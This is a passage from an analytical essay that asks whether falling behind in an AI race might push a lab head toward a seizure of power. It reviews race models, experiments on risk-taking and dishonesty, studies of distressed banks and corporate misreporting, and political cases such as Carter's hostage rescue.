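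Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised this model to races in which the faster side does not always win. The competitors are two states, each of which values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − η, where η is *enmity*, or how much a state loses if its rival wins instead. Each state also chooses a level of safety, the probability that its technology works without a disaster if it wins.

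In the limiting case where the faster side always wins and both sides know the gap in capability, Δ, their choices are:

leader's safety = Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1

laggard's safety = (1 − η) × leader's safety

With an enmity of 0.8, the laggard is always one-fifth as safe as the leader:

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 10% |
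| 0.8 or more | 100% | 20% |

The break-even rule explains the laggard's choice. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets 1 − η when the leader's technology works and nothing when it doesn't, so S is (1 − η) × leader's safety. Success is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0, so the break-even probability equals S. The laggard is willing to cut safety to S but no lower. It takes more risk than the leader because it has less to lose, which is the opportunity cost from the worked example.

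Both sides take the most risk when the gap between them is small, and a leader with a slim advantage is far more dangerous than one with a large advantage. In the table, a leader 0.1 ahead accepts an 87.5% chance of disaster, while a laggard 0.8 behind accepts 80%. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when luck plays a bigger part in who wins, cutting corners helps less and both sides usually become more careful.

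They also distinguish between being behind and believing that one is behind. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force estimated privately that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly rather than concede. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, most countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and do not try to catch up. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they differ in many other ways.

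In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a laggard that can wait and learn. The laggard cuts corners while behind only if the rivalry is bitter and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance of winning. Otherwise, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models a contest in which players differ in how much they value winning, but none starts ahead. The least careful player determines the risk of a catastrophe that hits everyone. Being more careful than that player lowers one's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players are equally reckless. How reckless they can be depends only on the player who most wants to win. On this account, one desperate lab head would make every other lab less careful, and an observer could not tell from the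 labs' safety practices which head was desperate.

Polborn also finds that having two competitors can be worse than having more. Being slightly more reckless than the others raises a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share of the resources goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) has a negative expected value for them.

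In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains why a company would do this. A catastrophe would harm it whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This reasoning applies equally to the companies in first and last place.

These models transfer poorly to a seizure of power because none of them includes what a lab head would personally suffer if the attempt failed. A lab head who refuses to cut corners on safety still suffers if someone else causes a disaster, so caution provides little protection, whereas one who refuses to attempt a seizure avoids prison for attempting it. The models do give a reason to expect that trailing labs will be careless with safety, which may be the more likely danger.

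### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the most direct test of how position affects people in an AI race, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move without seeing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also paid 1.4 points more, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

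At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of their moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had made half their moves unsafely had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the average player made unsafe moves 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. (In the 10% group, which they added later, the figure was 64.0%.) They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six coin-toss gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not. All six gambles paid something whichever way the coin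 fell, though, so they couldn't show how a person behaves when facing a loss.

The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis after these predictions failed. The strongest pattern concerned the opponent. When both players had moved safely in the previous round, a switch by the opponent to an unsafe move would have nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. Position had a weaker and less consistent effect. In the fullest version of the analysis, which also takes account of each player's first move, the estimates imply the following:

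| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players safe | −26% |
| Only the opponent unsafe | −7% |
| Only the player unsafe | +19% |
| Both players unsafe | +23% |

The first row supports the title. After two safe moves, a player who would move unsafely 50% of the time when level would do so about 57% of the time when one step behind. But this estimate is barely statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048). It is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113), and it narrowly misses significance in the type of model the researchers had preregistered (p = 0.064).

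The last two rows point the other way. After an unsafe move, players who were ahead were more likely than players who were behind to make another. Across all situations combined, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, though this could easily be chance.

Part of the difficulty is that unsafe moves put players ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same data that winners made unsafe moves 16 percentage points more often than losers. The experiment did not randomly assign players to be ahead or behind, so it cannot cleanly show whether players took risks because of their position or reached that position by taking risks. When Pham and colleagues sorted participants by how they played, they labelled only 5.6% as "catch-up", though they describe the sorting as rough.

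The rules also gave trailing players a financial reason to take risks. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and a player is one step behind going into the tenth round, which turns out to be the last. The player cannot catch up, because an unsafe move gains at most half a step on the rival, and cannot suffer a setback, because only the winner can. An unsafe move therefore earns the trailing player 1.4 extra points at no risk. The leader will win even with a safe move. An unsafe move would earn the leader the same 1.4 points but raise the chance of a setback by 9 percentage points. Since a setback would take away more than 100 points, the average loss from the added risk is more than 9 points.

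Players didn't know which round would be the last, so the choice was less clear-cut. Still, a purely selfish player with no feelings about losing would often play unsafely when far behind and safely when well ahead, so the incentives alone could produce the observed pattern. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that a fear of falling behind explains it. That fear may have contributed, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Their mathematical model reproduces the differences between the three groups using four simple strategies, none of which depends on who is ahead.

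A better test would randomly assign who starts behind and apply the setback to losers as well as winners. If trailing players still took risks that lowered their expected earnings, incentives would no longer explain their risk-taking.

The experiment's setback rule spared a player who took risks and lost, whereas a lab head who tried to seize power and failed would be the one facing trial. Even a clear effect of position in this game would therefore be weak evidence that a trailing lab head would risk prison.

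Pham and colleagues also had AI models play the game, in races with up to five companies. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose unsafe moves 20% of the time when leading and 33% when in last place. When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose unsafe moves more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). AI models are not substitutes for people, and other models behaved differently, but the result shows that a small change in the set-up can reverse the effect of position.

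### Risk-taking in sport

Professional athletes compete for far larger rewards than £2 and have practised for years. Weightlifting is especially useful because lifters announce the weight before they attempt it, so researchers can measure how much risk a lifter chose separately from whether the lift succeeded. Each lifter gets three attempts at each of two types of lift and can see rivals' results during the competition.

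Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that risk-taking rose and then fell as weightlifters' rank worsened. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those further down took less. This fits the models in which competitors gamble while something is within reach and give up when nothing is. It fits poorly with a simple rule that people gamble more the further behind they are. If the heads of AI labs respond to rank in the same way, the second-placed lab deserves more attention than the fifth.

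They also found that lifters performed worse than expected when close to the top, despite having more to gain. Pressure can therefore harm a front-runner's execution even if it doesn't change what they attempt.

As in the economists' models, a lifter near the top has a good reason to try a heavier weight, so these results don't show whether losses affect athletes psychologically. Golf offers a way to check, because tournaments pay players according to their total strokes, which makes a stroke saved worth the same on every hole. But every hole has a *par*, the number of strokes a good player should need, and players treat it as a target. Making a putt for par avoids a loss relative to that target, while making one for a birdie, one stroke better than par, secures a gain.

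In *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* (2011), Pope and Schweitzer analysed more than 2.5 million putts by professionals. The players made birdie putts about 2 percentage points less often than comparable par putts. They also hit birdie putts more cautiously, leaving more of them short. The players had no financial reason to treat the two kinds of putt differently, so the difference is good evidence that a reference point can influence experts with a lot at stake.

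An effect of 2 percentage points is small, however, and it concerns effort and caution on a single stroke. Experienced professional golfers also have thousands of chances to learn from such mistakes. A lab head deciding whether to seize power would have no such practice, so the bias could be larger. But a plot takes months or years, which leaves much more time to notice that the odds are bad than the few seconds a putt takes.

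### Whether losing makes people cheat

The risks discussed so far were all within the rules. Seizing power isn't, so premise 4 needs evidence that losing also makes people more willing to break rules. In the break-even rule, this effect would appear as lower inhibition. If the prospect of losing halved the 50-point inhibition in the earlier example, the losing lab head's break-even probability would fall from 60% to 40%, even if their attitude to risk stayed the same.

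Several experiments suggest that the prospect of a loss makes people less honest. In *Bounded Ethicality* (2009), Kern and Chugh described the same situations to some people as a possible gain and to others as a possible loss. Those who saw a possible loss were more willing to gather inside information about a business deal, and they lied more in a negotiation. In *Cheating and Loss Aversion* (2016), Grolleau, Kocher and Sutan paid people to solve number puzzles. When participants reported their own scores without supervision, they exaggerated far more to avoid losing money than to gain it.

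Later studies have given mixed results. Schindler and Pfattheicher (2017), in *The Frame of the Game*, also found more dishonesty when people stood to lose, using die rolls and coin tosses that only the participant could see. But Charness, Blanco-Jimenez and colleagues (2019), in *Cheating, Incentives, and Money Manipulation*, found no sign of this effect in a similar die-rolling task. Participants cheated less when they handled the money themselves, particularly when they stood to lose. Physically taking money seems to make dishonesty harder to excuse, and seizing power would be much harder to excuse than that.

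Kern and Chugh's last experiment matters most here. The extra dishonesty appeared when people had to decide quickly, and it vanished when they had time to think. A lab head might lie to an investor on the spur of the moment after a rival's announcement. Planning a seizure would leave plenty of time for second thoughts, though it would also leave time to invent justifications. (*Companies and banks in trouble* covers crimes that companies commit over longer periods.)

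These experiments also differ from a race in that a person who might lose money isn't necessarily behind anyone. *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior* (Schurr and Ritov, 2016) examined competition directly. People competed and then did an unrelated task in which they could take money from someone else by lying. Winners took more than losers. People who had succeeded by luck, or by meeting a personal goal, did not show the same effect. Schurr and Ritov's explanation is that beating other people makes winners feel entitled to more.

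The two sets of findings are compatible, because people may cheat to avoid losing while the outcome is still open and also feel entitled to cheat after they have won. For lab heads, that would mean both those who are behind and those who are ahead become less inhibited. A founder who believes their talent put the company in first place might feel entitled to decide what happens with the technology, and would have better AI than their rivals to help them do it. But the participants in these studies took small sums, alone and with almost no chance of punishment. A lab head who wanted to take over a state would probably need helpers, who would have their own inhibitions and could report the plan.

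## Companies and banks in trouble

Companies and banks have far more at stake than the participants in those experiments, and managers, directors and lenders can object to a reckless plan. Banks are a good place to start because many economists assume that failing banks gamble.

### Distressed banks in the United States

A bank's *equity* is what its owners would have left after it paid its debts, and most banks have little of it. *Moral hazard* is economists' term for the temptation to gamble at the expense of depositors or their insurer. This temptation should be strongest when the owners have almost no equity left to lose.

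Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) tested this idea in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, which they revised as *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020). They used the quarterly reports of US commercial banks from 1985 to 1994 (15,915 banks) and from 2005 to 2014 (8,131 banks), periods that each include a banking crisis. They classed a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth both for equity as a share of assets and for that share relative to how much the bank's profits normally varied. A bank's average chance of failing within three years was about 2%, and distress raised it by more than 20 percentage points.

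A gambling bank would borrow more and make riskier loans. On average, distressed banks did the opposite. They were losing about 7% of their equity each quarter, a pace that would use up a quarter of it in a year. Yet outside the crisis years of 2009 to 2011, their equity rose over the following year by about 0.8% of assets compared with other banks. This is a large change, since their equity had averaged only 4.3% of assets in the first period and 5.7% in the second. They raised new equity, cut dividends by a quarter or more, and shrank:

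| Change over the following year, compared with other banks | 1985–1994 | 2009–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | −8.3% | −10.2% |
| Loans | −8.9% | −9.5% |
| Branches | −3.4% | −5.9% |
| Employees | −7.1% | −7.4% |

They also offered depositors slightly lower interest rates, whereas a bank that wanted money for new bets would offer higher ones. Their earnings became steadier, and they did not lend more to their own executives.

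Banks that failed within the year dropped out of the data, which could make distressed banks look more cautious on average than they were. Ben-David and colleagues therefore examined failing banks' last quarters and found that they too had cut assets and staff. In the first period, however, distressed banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than those that survived, which does fit the idea of gambling.

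### Why most of them held back

One reason is *charter value*, the future profit a bank can earn if it stays in business. Most distressed banks did not fail, so their owners still had something to protect. In terms of the break-even rule, S was well above F. The average distressed bank in this study still had some equity, unlike the insolvent bank in the earlier example. The findings therefore suggest that a bank can be in serious trouble while its owners still have something to lose, but they don't show what banks do when their owners have nothing to lose.

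Managers' concern for their own careers also affects how much risk they take. Chief executives often lose their jobs when a company goes bankrupt, and their skills may be worth less at another company. This favours caution while a cautious plan can still save the company. But Ben-David and colleagues note that managers with no profitable projects may choose risky ones for some chance of keeping their jobs.

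Earlier studies they review also found that banks took more risk when shareholders had more control, and that deposit insurance encouraged risk at banks with a large controlling shareholder. A founder who runs and controls an AI lab is both a manager with a career to lose and a controlling shareholder, so it's unclear from this evidence how much risk the founder would take.

Regulators and creditors also limit what a weak bank can do, since supervisors can close it and depositors can withdraw their money. In 1991 the United States passed a law that made regulators intervene earlier, and for the next few years distressed banks rebuilt over 50% more equity than before. But the improvement did not last into the second period, and the main findings stayed the same when Ben-David and colleagues left out the banks that the law restricted.

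Still, supervisors can pressure a bank informally, so the data cannot show how cautious managers would have been without that pressure. This matters because no supervisor can close an AI lab for running short of capital, although its investors can withhold money.

### Banks that did gamble

The best-known example is the American savings and loan associations, mortgage lenders that failed in large numbers in the 1980s. Ben-David and colleagues quote Benston and Kaufman's account of "zombie" associations that paid above-market rates to attract deposits and then lent the money at below-market rates. Their own study covers commercial banks, so it does not refute this account of savings and loans. Belief in the account was one reason for the 1991 law.

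They also cite Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen, who found that listed US banks tended to move into riskier assets after their share prices slumped. Baldursson and Portes report that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own owners and other large borrowers after markets seized up in August 2007. At one bank, shareholders who had become its largest borrowers defaulted, then offered the bank's own shares as collateral to keep it from taking their other assets. The bank eventually collapsed. These owners were using the bank to protect their personal fortunes, which is a stronger motive than saving the bank.

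Other studies suggest that firms in trouble become more cautious. Banks that lost heavily when oil prices fell in 2014 reduced their debts, and insurers hit hard by the financial crisis reduced their risks. About a third of Italian banks whose profits had dropped sharply recovered, and those were the banks that cut lending to their riskiest borrowers. Gilje, who could observe the risk of individual projects at non-financial companies, found that the companies chose safer projects as they approached distress.

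In 2019 Ben-David and colleagues wrote that none of their results fitted gambling for resurrection. The more careful 2020 version concludes that moral hazard doesn't dominate the behaviour of the average distressed bank, and that some distressed banks probably do take more risk. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that banks could take risks that no available measure detects, but think it unlikely that the average bank did so while reducing every visible risk. Hidden risk-taking is a bigger problem when applying these results to a seizure of power, because a plotter would have every reason to make the company look prudent.

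### Companies below their targets

Most companies have no insured depositors to absorb their losses, so their managers have less to gain from reckless bets. Research on them starts from the *aspiration level*, the performance that managers regard as satisfactory. It works much like a reference point, and researchers usually estimate it from the past results of the company or the results of its rivals. In the *behavioral theory of the firm*, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963, managers whose company falls below this level search for a remedy and become more willing to take risks.

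March and Zur Shapira later added a *survival point*, the level of performance at which the company fails. They argued that managers below their target take more risk when they are thinking about the target, but less when they are thinking about survival. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, proposed that managers focus on whichever point is closer. Suppose two companies aim for a return of 10% and earn 6%. One would fail at 4%, and the other could survive a loss of 10%. Under this proposal, the managers of the fragile company would play safe, because they are two points from failure and four from their target. The managers of the sturdy one are much closer to their target than to failure, so they would take a risk to reach it.

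In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) drew on earlier research to argue that people and organisations under threat consider less information and fall back on what they already know how to do, and that control moves up the hierarchy to fewer people. Managers close to failure may therefore never think of the risky option, whereas in March and Shapira's account they see it and may decide against it.

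The two accounts also differ about a company that is well below its target but in no danger of failing. March and Shapira expect such a company to take more risks. Threat rigidity predicts fewer risks if its managers feel threatened anyway, as the head of a rich AI lab might after losing first place.

Threat rigidity could make a seizure of power either less likely or more likely. An executive who clings to routine is unlikely to think of something as unfamiliar as a coup. But if control has passed to fewer people, fewer colleagues could stop an executive who does think of one.

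### Tests of the two accounts

Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies that showed how performance below target affected corporate risk-taking. Four reported more risk-taking and two reported less, which surprised the researchers in both cases. One of those two, Wiseman and Bromiley's *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations* (1996), found that companies already in decline took less risk as their results worsened.

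In their own study, Audia and Greve followed 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995 and measured how much each expanded its factories. Expansion is risky in this industry because demand swings widely and a shipyard is hard to sell. As profits fell further below their past level, small shipbuilders expanded less. The largest either bought more machinery or showed no clear change, depending on the measures of profit and expansion. The difference remained after Audia and Greve accounted for cash flow, so a lack of money at the small companies doesn't fully explain it.

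This fits March and Shapira's account well, although 11 companies in one industry is a small sample. However, falling behind other shipbuilders had no clear effect on expansion. Managers responded to their own company's past, which is a problem for the argument about losing lab heads because that argument depends on comparisons with rivals. Audia and Greve suggest that shipbuilders differed too much for such comparisons to seem useful, and note that an earlier study of radio stations, which are more alike, found strong effects of comparison. AI labs that sell similar products and compete on the same tests seem closer to the radio stations.

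Miller and Chen (2004), in *Variable organizational risk preferences*, tested March and Shapira's model directly and found less support for its prediction that firms become cautious as they near failure. According to Audia and Greve's summary, firms took more risks as their results worsened, whether they were weak, middling or strong performers, though the strength of the effect varied.

Larger reviews have not settled the question. *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2019) combined 263 estimates from 156 studies of how organisations respond to results above or below target. The average effects were small and differed in direction, ranging from −0.106 to 0.055 depending on the type of target, response and company. The responses included any search for solutions or change of course, much of which involves little risk. *Organizational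 responses to performance feedback* (Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler, 2021) reviewed 113 studies and also found that results often conflicted. On threat rigidity, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) concluded that after four decades researchers still needed to work out which threats make organisations rigid and under what conditions.

Being behind is therefore a poor predictor of risk-taking for companies in general, and distance from failure may be a better one. If AI labs behave like the shipbuilders, a trailing lab with a wealthy parent company should take bigger lawful risks than one about to run out of money. But if the lab running out of money has no safe way to survive, gambling for resurrection implies that it would take the bigger risks.

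### Lawbreaking by companies that fall behind

A struggling company can become more cautious about investing but more willing to cheat. A new factory uses up money the company needs, while falsifying its accounts costs little at first and may keep lenders from leaving.

In *Incentives to Cheat* (2007), Harris and Bromiley studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of irregularities. An earlier version, *Financial Misrepresentation, Executive Compensation, and Firm Performance* (2005), gives detailed results. They began with 919 corrections that US companies announced between January 1997 and June 2002, and matched 435 of the companies with others of similar size in the same industry that had made no such correction.

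Companies far below their industry's average return were much more likely to have misreported. INFORMS, which published the 2007 article, put the ordinary chance that a company would misreport and be found out at 9% over five years. In the 2005 version, the estimate for the worst performers in an industry was 45%. Being slightly below average made little difference, and the risk rose steeply only once a company was more than 20% below.

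Harris and Bromiley give two possible explanations, which match the two theories of desperate gambling, but the data cannot distinguish between them. Managers may come to see the industry average as a level they have to reach, which is close to prospect theory. Or chief executives may expect the board to dismiss them after several bad years, which would give them a reason to gamble for resurrection.

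Pay in stock options was also linked to misreporting. The estimated risk stayed low until options made up more than 76% of a chief executive's pay, then rose to 21% in the highest group. Bonuses had no clear effect. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, so it pays only if the share price rises above that level. Suppose the fixed price is $100 and the shares trade at $80. A gamble with an even chance of moving the price to $120 or $40 leaves the average unchanged, but it gives the executive an even chance of a $20 profit per share, where doing nothing gives none. Someone who owned the shares would lose $40 on each if the gamble failed. A lab head's incentives may therefore depend on the form of their wealth as well as on whether their lab is ahead or behind.

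These figures overstate how often executives deliberately broke the law. INFORMS reports that only about one in ten of the corrections involved fraud or illegal practices, and the rest included errors and aggressive accounting. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the head of a losing lab would already be hiding a fraud and so have less to lose from another crime.

### Lawbreaking by successful companies

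In the 2005 version, Harris and Bromiley also found, unexpectedly, that companies were more likely to misreport if they had done much better than in their own recent past. A company whose return on assets had risen by 40 percentage points in a year had an estimated risk of over 35%. They suggest that an exceptional year raises everyone's expectations, including the managers' own. If the year was partly luck, the company cannot repeat it honestly and may fake the next year's results. Alternatively, some of the exceptional results may already have been false.

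*Why "good" firms do bad things* (Mishina, Dykes and colleagues, 2010) found a similar pattern for a wider range of offences. The researchers studied 194 large US manufacturers between 1990 and 1999 and found almost 500 incidents of illegal conduct, according to *Doing Well by Doing Bad* in strategy+business. They counted only offences meant to benefit the company, such as tax violations, and left out executives who stole for themselves. Companies were more likely to break the law when their performance exceeded their own aspirations, and also when it exceeded outsiders' expectations. Exceeding outsiders' expectations had a stronger effect at prominent companies, which the researchers identified from *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired.

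Mishina and colleagues explain this with loss aversion and hubris. Managers at a successful company may treat continued success as their reference point, so that an ordinary year feels like a loss. Reporting it honestly will probably disappoint investors, while managers who cheat may escape both the disappointment and any punishment. The losing lab head faces the same choice between a likely loss and a gamble in premise 1. Hubris may also lead managers with a long run of success to think that they will not get caught or that the rules do not apply to them. Schurr and Ritov's finding that winners cheated more than losers fits the hubris explanation.

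Both studies count only offences that somebody discovered. Mishina acknowledged this problem to The State News (2009), and it could affect the comparison between strong and weak companies. Journalists and regulators probably watch famous companies more closely, so they would discover more of those companies' offences. But a new chief executive at a failing company may examine old accounts more carefully, which would expose more offences there. Mishina and colleagues also studied only members of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so even the weaker performers in their sample were successful by most standards.

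The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Poor performers in Harris and Bromiley's data were behind their rivals, while the high performers in both studies had exceeded their own targets or other people's expectations. Because the AI industry is growing fast, a trailing lab might be growing faster than its investors expected and still be losing ground to the leader.

### Front-runners with more to live up to

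These findings weaken the assumption that a front-runner is safe because it is satisfied. The worked example assumed that the front-runner would certainly win and would treat winning as neutral. If success has instead raised its expectations to an outcome worth 200, twice the value of winning, then winning feels like a loss of 100. With the 1992 figures and a 5% chance that a seizure succeeds, the extra value that ruling must have to justify the attempt falls from about 3,140 to 2,340. That is still far more than the 437 needed for a losing lab head who has not accepted defeat, because the front-runner would be staking first place on the attempt.

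Rising expectations therefore narrow the gap between the two without closing it. Hubris could narrow it more. A front-runner who believes success is likely will gamble for a smaller prize, and one who feels entitled to power has fewer inhibitions about seizing it. Both effects can occur even if the front-runner doesn't feel that they are losing anything.

Seizing power would be a long step beyond corporate crime for any company, strong or weak. Managers who misstate one quarter's profits can hope to correct the figures later, and many of the penalties fall on the company. The organisers of a seizure could not quietly reverse it, and they would personally face the penalties if it failed.

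## Political leaders about to lose power

Political leaders are the nearest precedent for a lab head who tries to seize power. A president who closes parliament is gambling for power, whereas executives who falsify accounts usually want to keep a job or hold up a share price. Most research on how leaders respond to losses, though, concerns lawful gambles in foreign policy.

McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998) uses prospect theory to explain decisions by American presidents in four crises. Taliaferro's *Balancing Risks* (2004) makes a similar case about great powers that intervene in distant regions to avoid losing standing. McDermott's account of a failed hostage rescue shows how such an explanation works and where it is weak.

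### Carter and the hostages in Tehran

In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took 66 people hostage. By the following April they still held 53, and negotiations had collapsed. President Jimmy Carter had led Ronald Reagan two to one in the election polls in December, but by the spring he had fallen behind Reagan for the first time and lost two primaries to a challenger in his own party. Sixty percent of Americans thought he was too soft on Iran.

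Carter's advisers considered five options. From least to most risky, as they saw it, he could wait, impose sanctions, send soldiers to rescue the hostages, mine Iran's harbours or launch an all-out attack. He chose the rescue. Eight helicopters were to fly 600 miles to a site in the desert, meet transport planes there, hide near Tehran for a day and take part in a raid on the embassy the next night. The plan needed six working helicopters, but only five reached the site in working order, so the mission ended before anyone got near Tehran. As the force withdrew, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight men died. Iran released the hostages nine months later, after negotiations, about two minutes into Reagan's presidency.

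McDermott argues that Carter had never accepted the seizure of the embassy as the new status quo. He still judged his options against the situation before it, and the rescue was the only option that could restore that situation at once. He rejected mining the harbours and going to war, which would also have been dangerous but would not have freed anyone. This is close to the break-even effect that Thaler and Johnson found.

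The case is more persuasive because Carter's advisers reached different conclusions from the same facts. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, was most concerned with the hostages' lives. None had died, so he considered the situation bad but bearable and advised patience. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, pressed for a rescue because American prestige seemed to be falling every week. Carter had usually been closer to Vance, personally and in outlook, but he sided with Brzezinski, and Vance resigned. McDermott's explanation is that Carter and Brzezinski both saw themselves as losing and Vance did not. But Brzezinski was also readier to use force in general, and his influence had been growing since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan a few months earlier. He may have favoured the rescue for reasons largely unrelated to his reference point.

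Carter also may not have known he was taking a long shot. When planning began, the officer who would lead the mission put its chance of success at zero. After months of preparation the planners had become much more confident, and Carter wrote in his diary after the failure that "we had every possibility of success". If he believed that, he misjudged the odds and need not have been seeking risk. In terms of the break-even rule, his threshold would have been right but his estimate of p too high. In *Bad World*, Johnson and Tierney (2019) say that leaders tend both to exaggerate the threats they face and to be overconfident about their ability to deal with them.

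The election gave Carter another possible reason to attempt the rescue. A president who expects to lose in November has less to fear from a failed mission in April, so he may gamble for resurrection. Brzezinski insisted that he and Carter never discussed how their options in Iran would affect politics at home, but Hamilton Jordan, the White House chief of staff, recalled hoping that a rescue would show the president's opponents he was not indecisive. Voters, who had opposed a military raid by two to one in December, had also changed their minds.

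Even the claim that Carter chose a risky option depends on the definition of risk. McDermott measures risk by the spread of possible outcomes, which makes the rescue the riskiest of the five options, because it offered the best result as well as some of the worst. Carter's advisers ranked it third for risk, so by their ranking a president facing heavy losses chose the option in the middle.

### Losses read back from the choice

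Another of McDermott's cases shows most clearly the problem with reference points that Levy raised. The Shah of Iran, an American ally, left his country in January 1979 during a revolution. Carter declined to admit him to the United States that spring, let him in for medical treatment in October, and pushed him out again after the students took the embassy. McDermott describes this as about as close to a controlled experiment as the real world offers, because the same people faced the same question several times. In her account, Carter was cautious in the spring, when he was in a position of gains, but took a risk in October because he was by then in a position of losses.

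This explanation depends heavily on how McDermott labels Carter's situation and his options. She admits that it isn't obvious Carter was enjoying gains in early 1979, and argues that he was doing well by the standards of his own presidency. In June, between the two decisions, one poll found that only 20% of Americans approved of his foreign policy. She also counts both letting the Shah in and forcing him out as risks. Either may well have been one, but if opposite actions can both confirm the theory, it is hard to think of a decision in those months that would have counted against it. Carter also learned in October that the Shah was seriously ill, which was a reason to admit him whatever Carter's attitude to risk.

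In *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making* (2019), Vieider and Vis make a similar complaint about political applications in general, which they think use the theory selectively and rationalise decisions after the fact. According to Vis and Kuijpers in *Prospect theory and foreign policy decision-making* (2018), the part most often left out is probability weighting. Probability weighting can reverse the usual prediction. Under the fourfold pattern, a leader may take a long shot at a great prize without facing a loss. A president with a 5% chance of losing office should avoid risk, like someone buying insurance, while one with a 95% chance should be tempted to gamble.

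"Facing a loss" is therefore too vague to predict how a leader will act. Carter had a two-to-one lead in December 1979, so he had something to lose but would probably keep it, and he was patient. *Prospect Theory and Political Decision-Making*, a review of this literature, asks researchers to pay more attention to how probabilities are spread across a leader's options. For AI labs, this suggests that a lab head who has just begun to worry about a rival would become more careful at first, and more willing to take risks later, when losing looks likely.

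### Experiments on serving politicians

Unlike case studies, experiments can separate a leader's attitude to losses from everything else going on in a crisis. Several teams have run such experiments with serving politicians.

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel a version of a well-known problem about a disease outbreak. One programme to fight the disease has a certain result. The other is a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Some participants read about the results as lives saved and others as deaths, although the numbers are equivalent. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* report how many chose the gamble:

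| Group | Results described as gains | Results described as losses |
|---|---|---|
| 154 politicians | 41% | 80% |
| 1,557 citizens | 36% | 71% |

The description shifted the politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and the citizens' by 35, so experience of office did not make the politicians less susceptible. The effect was large in Belgium and Canada. In Israel it was smaller, from 53% to 69%, and could be due to chance because only 29 politicians took part there.

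A second experiment tested whether politicians would put more money into a programme that had already lost some. In the scenario, a government had put $500 million into a loan programme for small businesses, the programme had returned less than expected, and officials wanted another $100 million to recover the shortfall. Among 382 politicians, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens. Sheffer and colleagues take this as a stronger tendency to escalate in the face of losses. I am less sure, because the officials projected that the extra money would come back along with everything lost so far, which made a yes vote a reasonable investment on the facts given. If past losses were driving the votes, a bigger loss should have produced more yes votes, but 86% of politicians voted yes when the shortfall was $50 million and 81% when it was $200 million, a difference small enough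 to be chance. Adding that an election was a month away made no clear difference either.

Linde and Vis (2017) found in *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?* that Dutch members of parliament also departed from expected utility in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. The politicians made some decisions for real money and others in invented political scenarios. In the scenarios, their reference points seemed to depend more on votes than on policy. If the heads of AI labs are similar, they may judge how they are doing by their company's position and much less by whether AI is turning out as they hoped.

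The same politicians distorted probabilities less than the comparison group of students, according to a later summary by Vis and Stolwijk in *In 'A League of Their Own?'*. This matters for premise 3 because a politician who overweights a 5% chance only slightly will be less tempted by a long shot than the student in the 1992 experiment, even if both dislike losing equally. *How politicians make decisions under risk*, an earlier experiment, similarly found that politicians violated expected utility theory but were less cautious about gains and less keen to gamble over losses than students.

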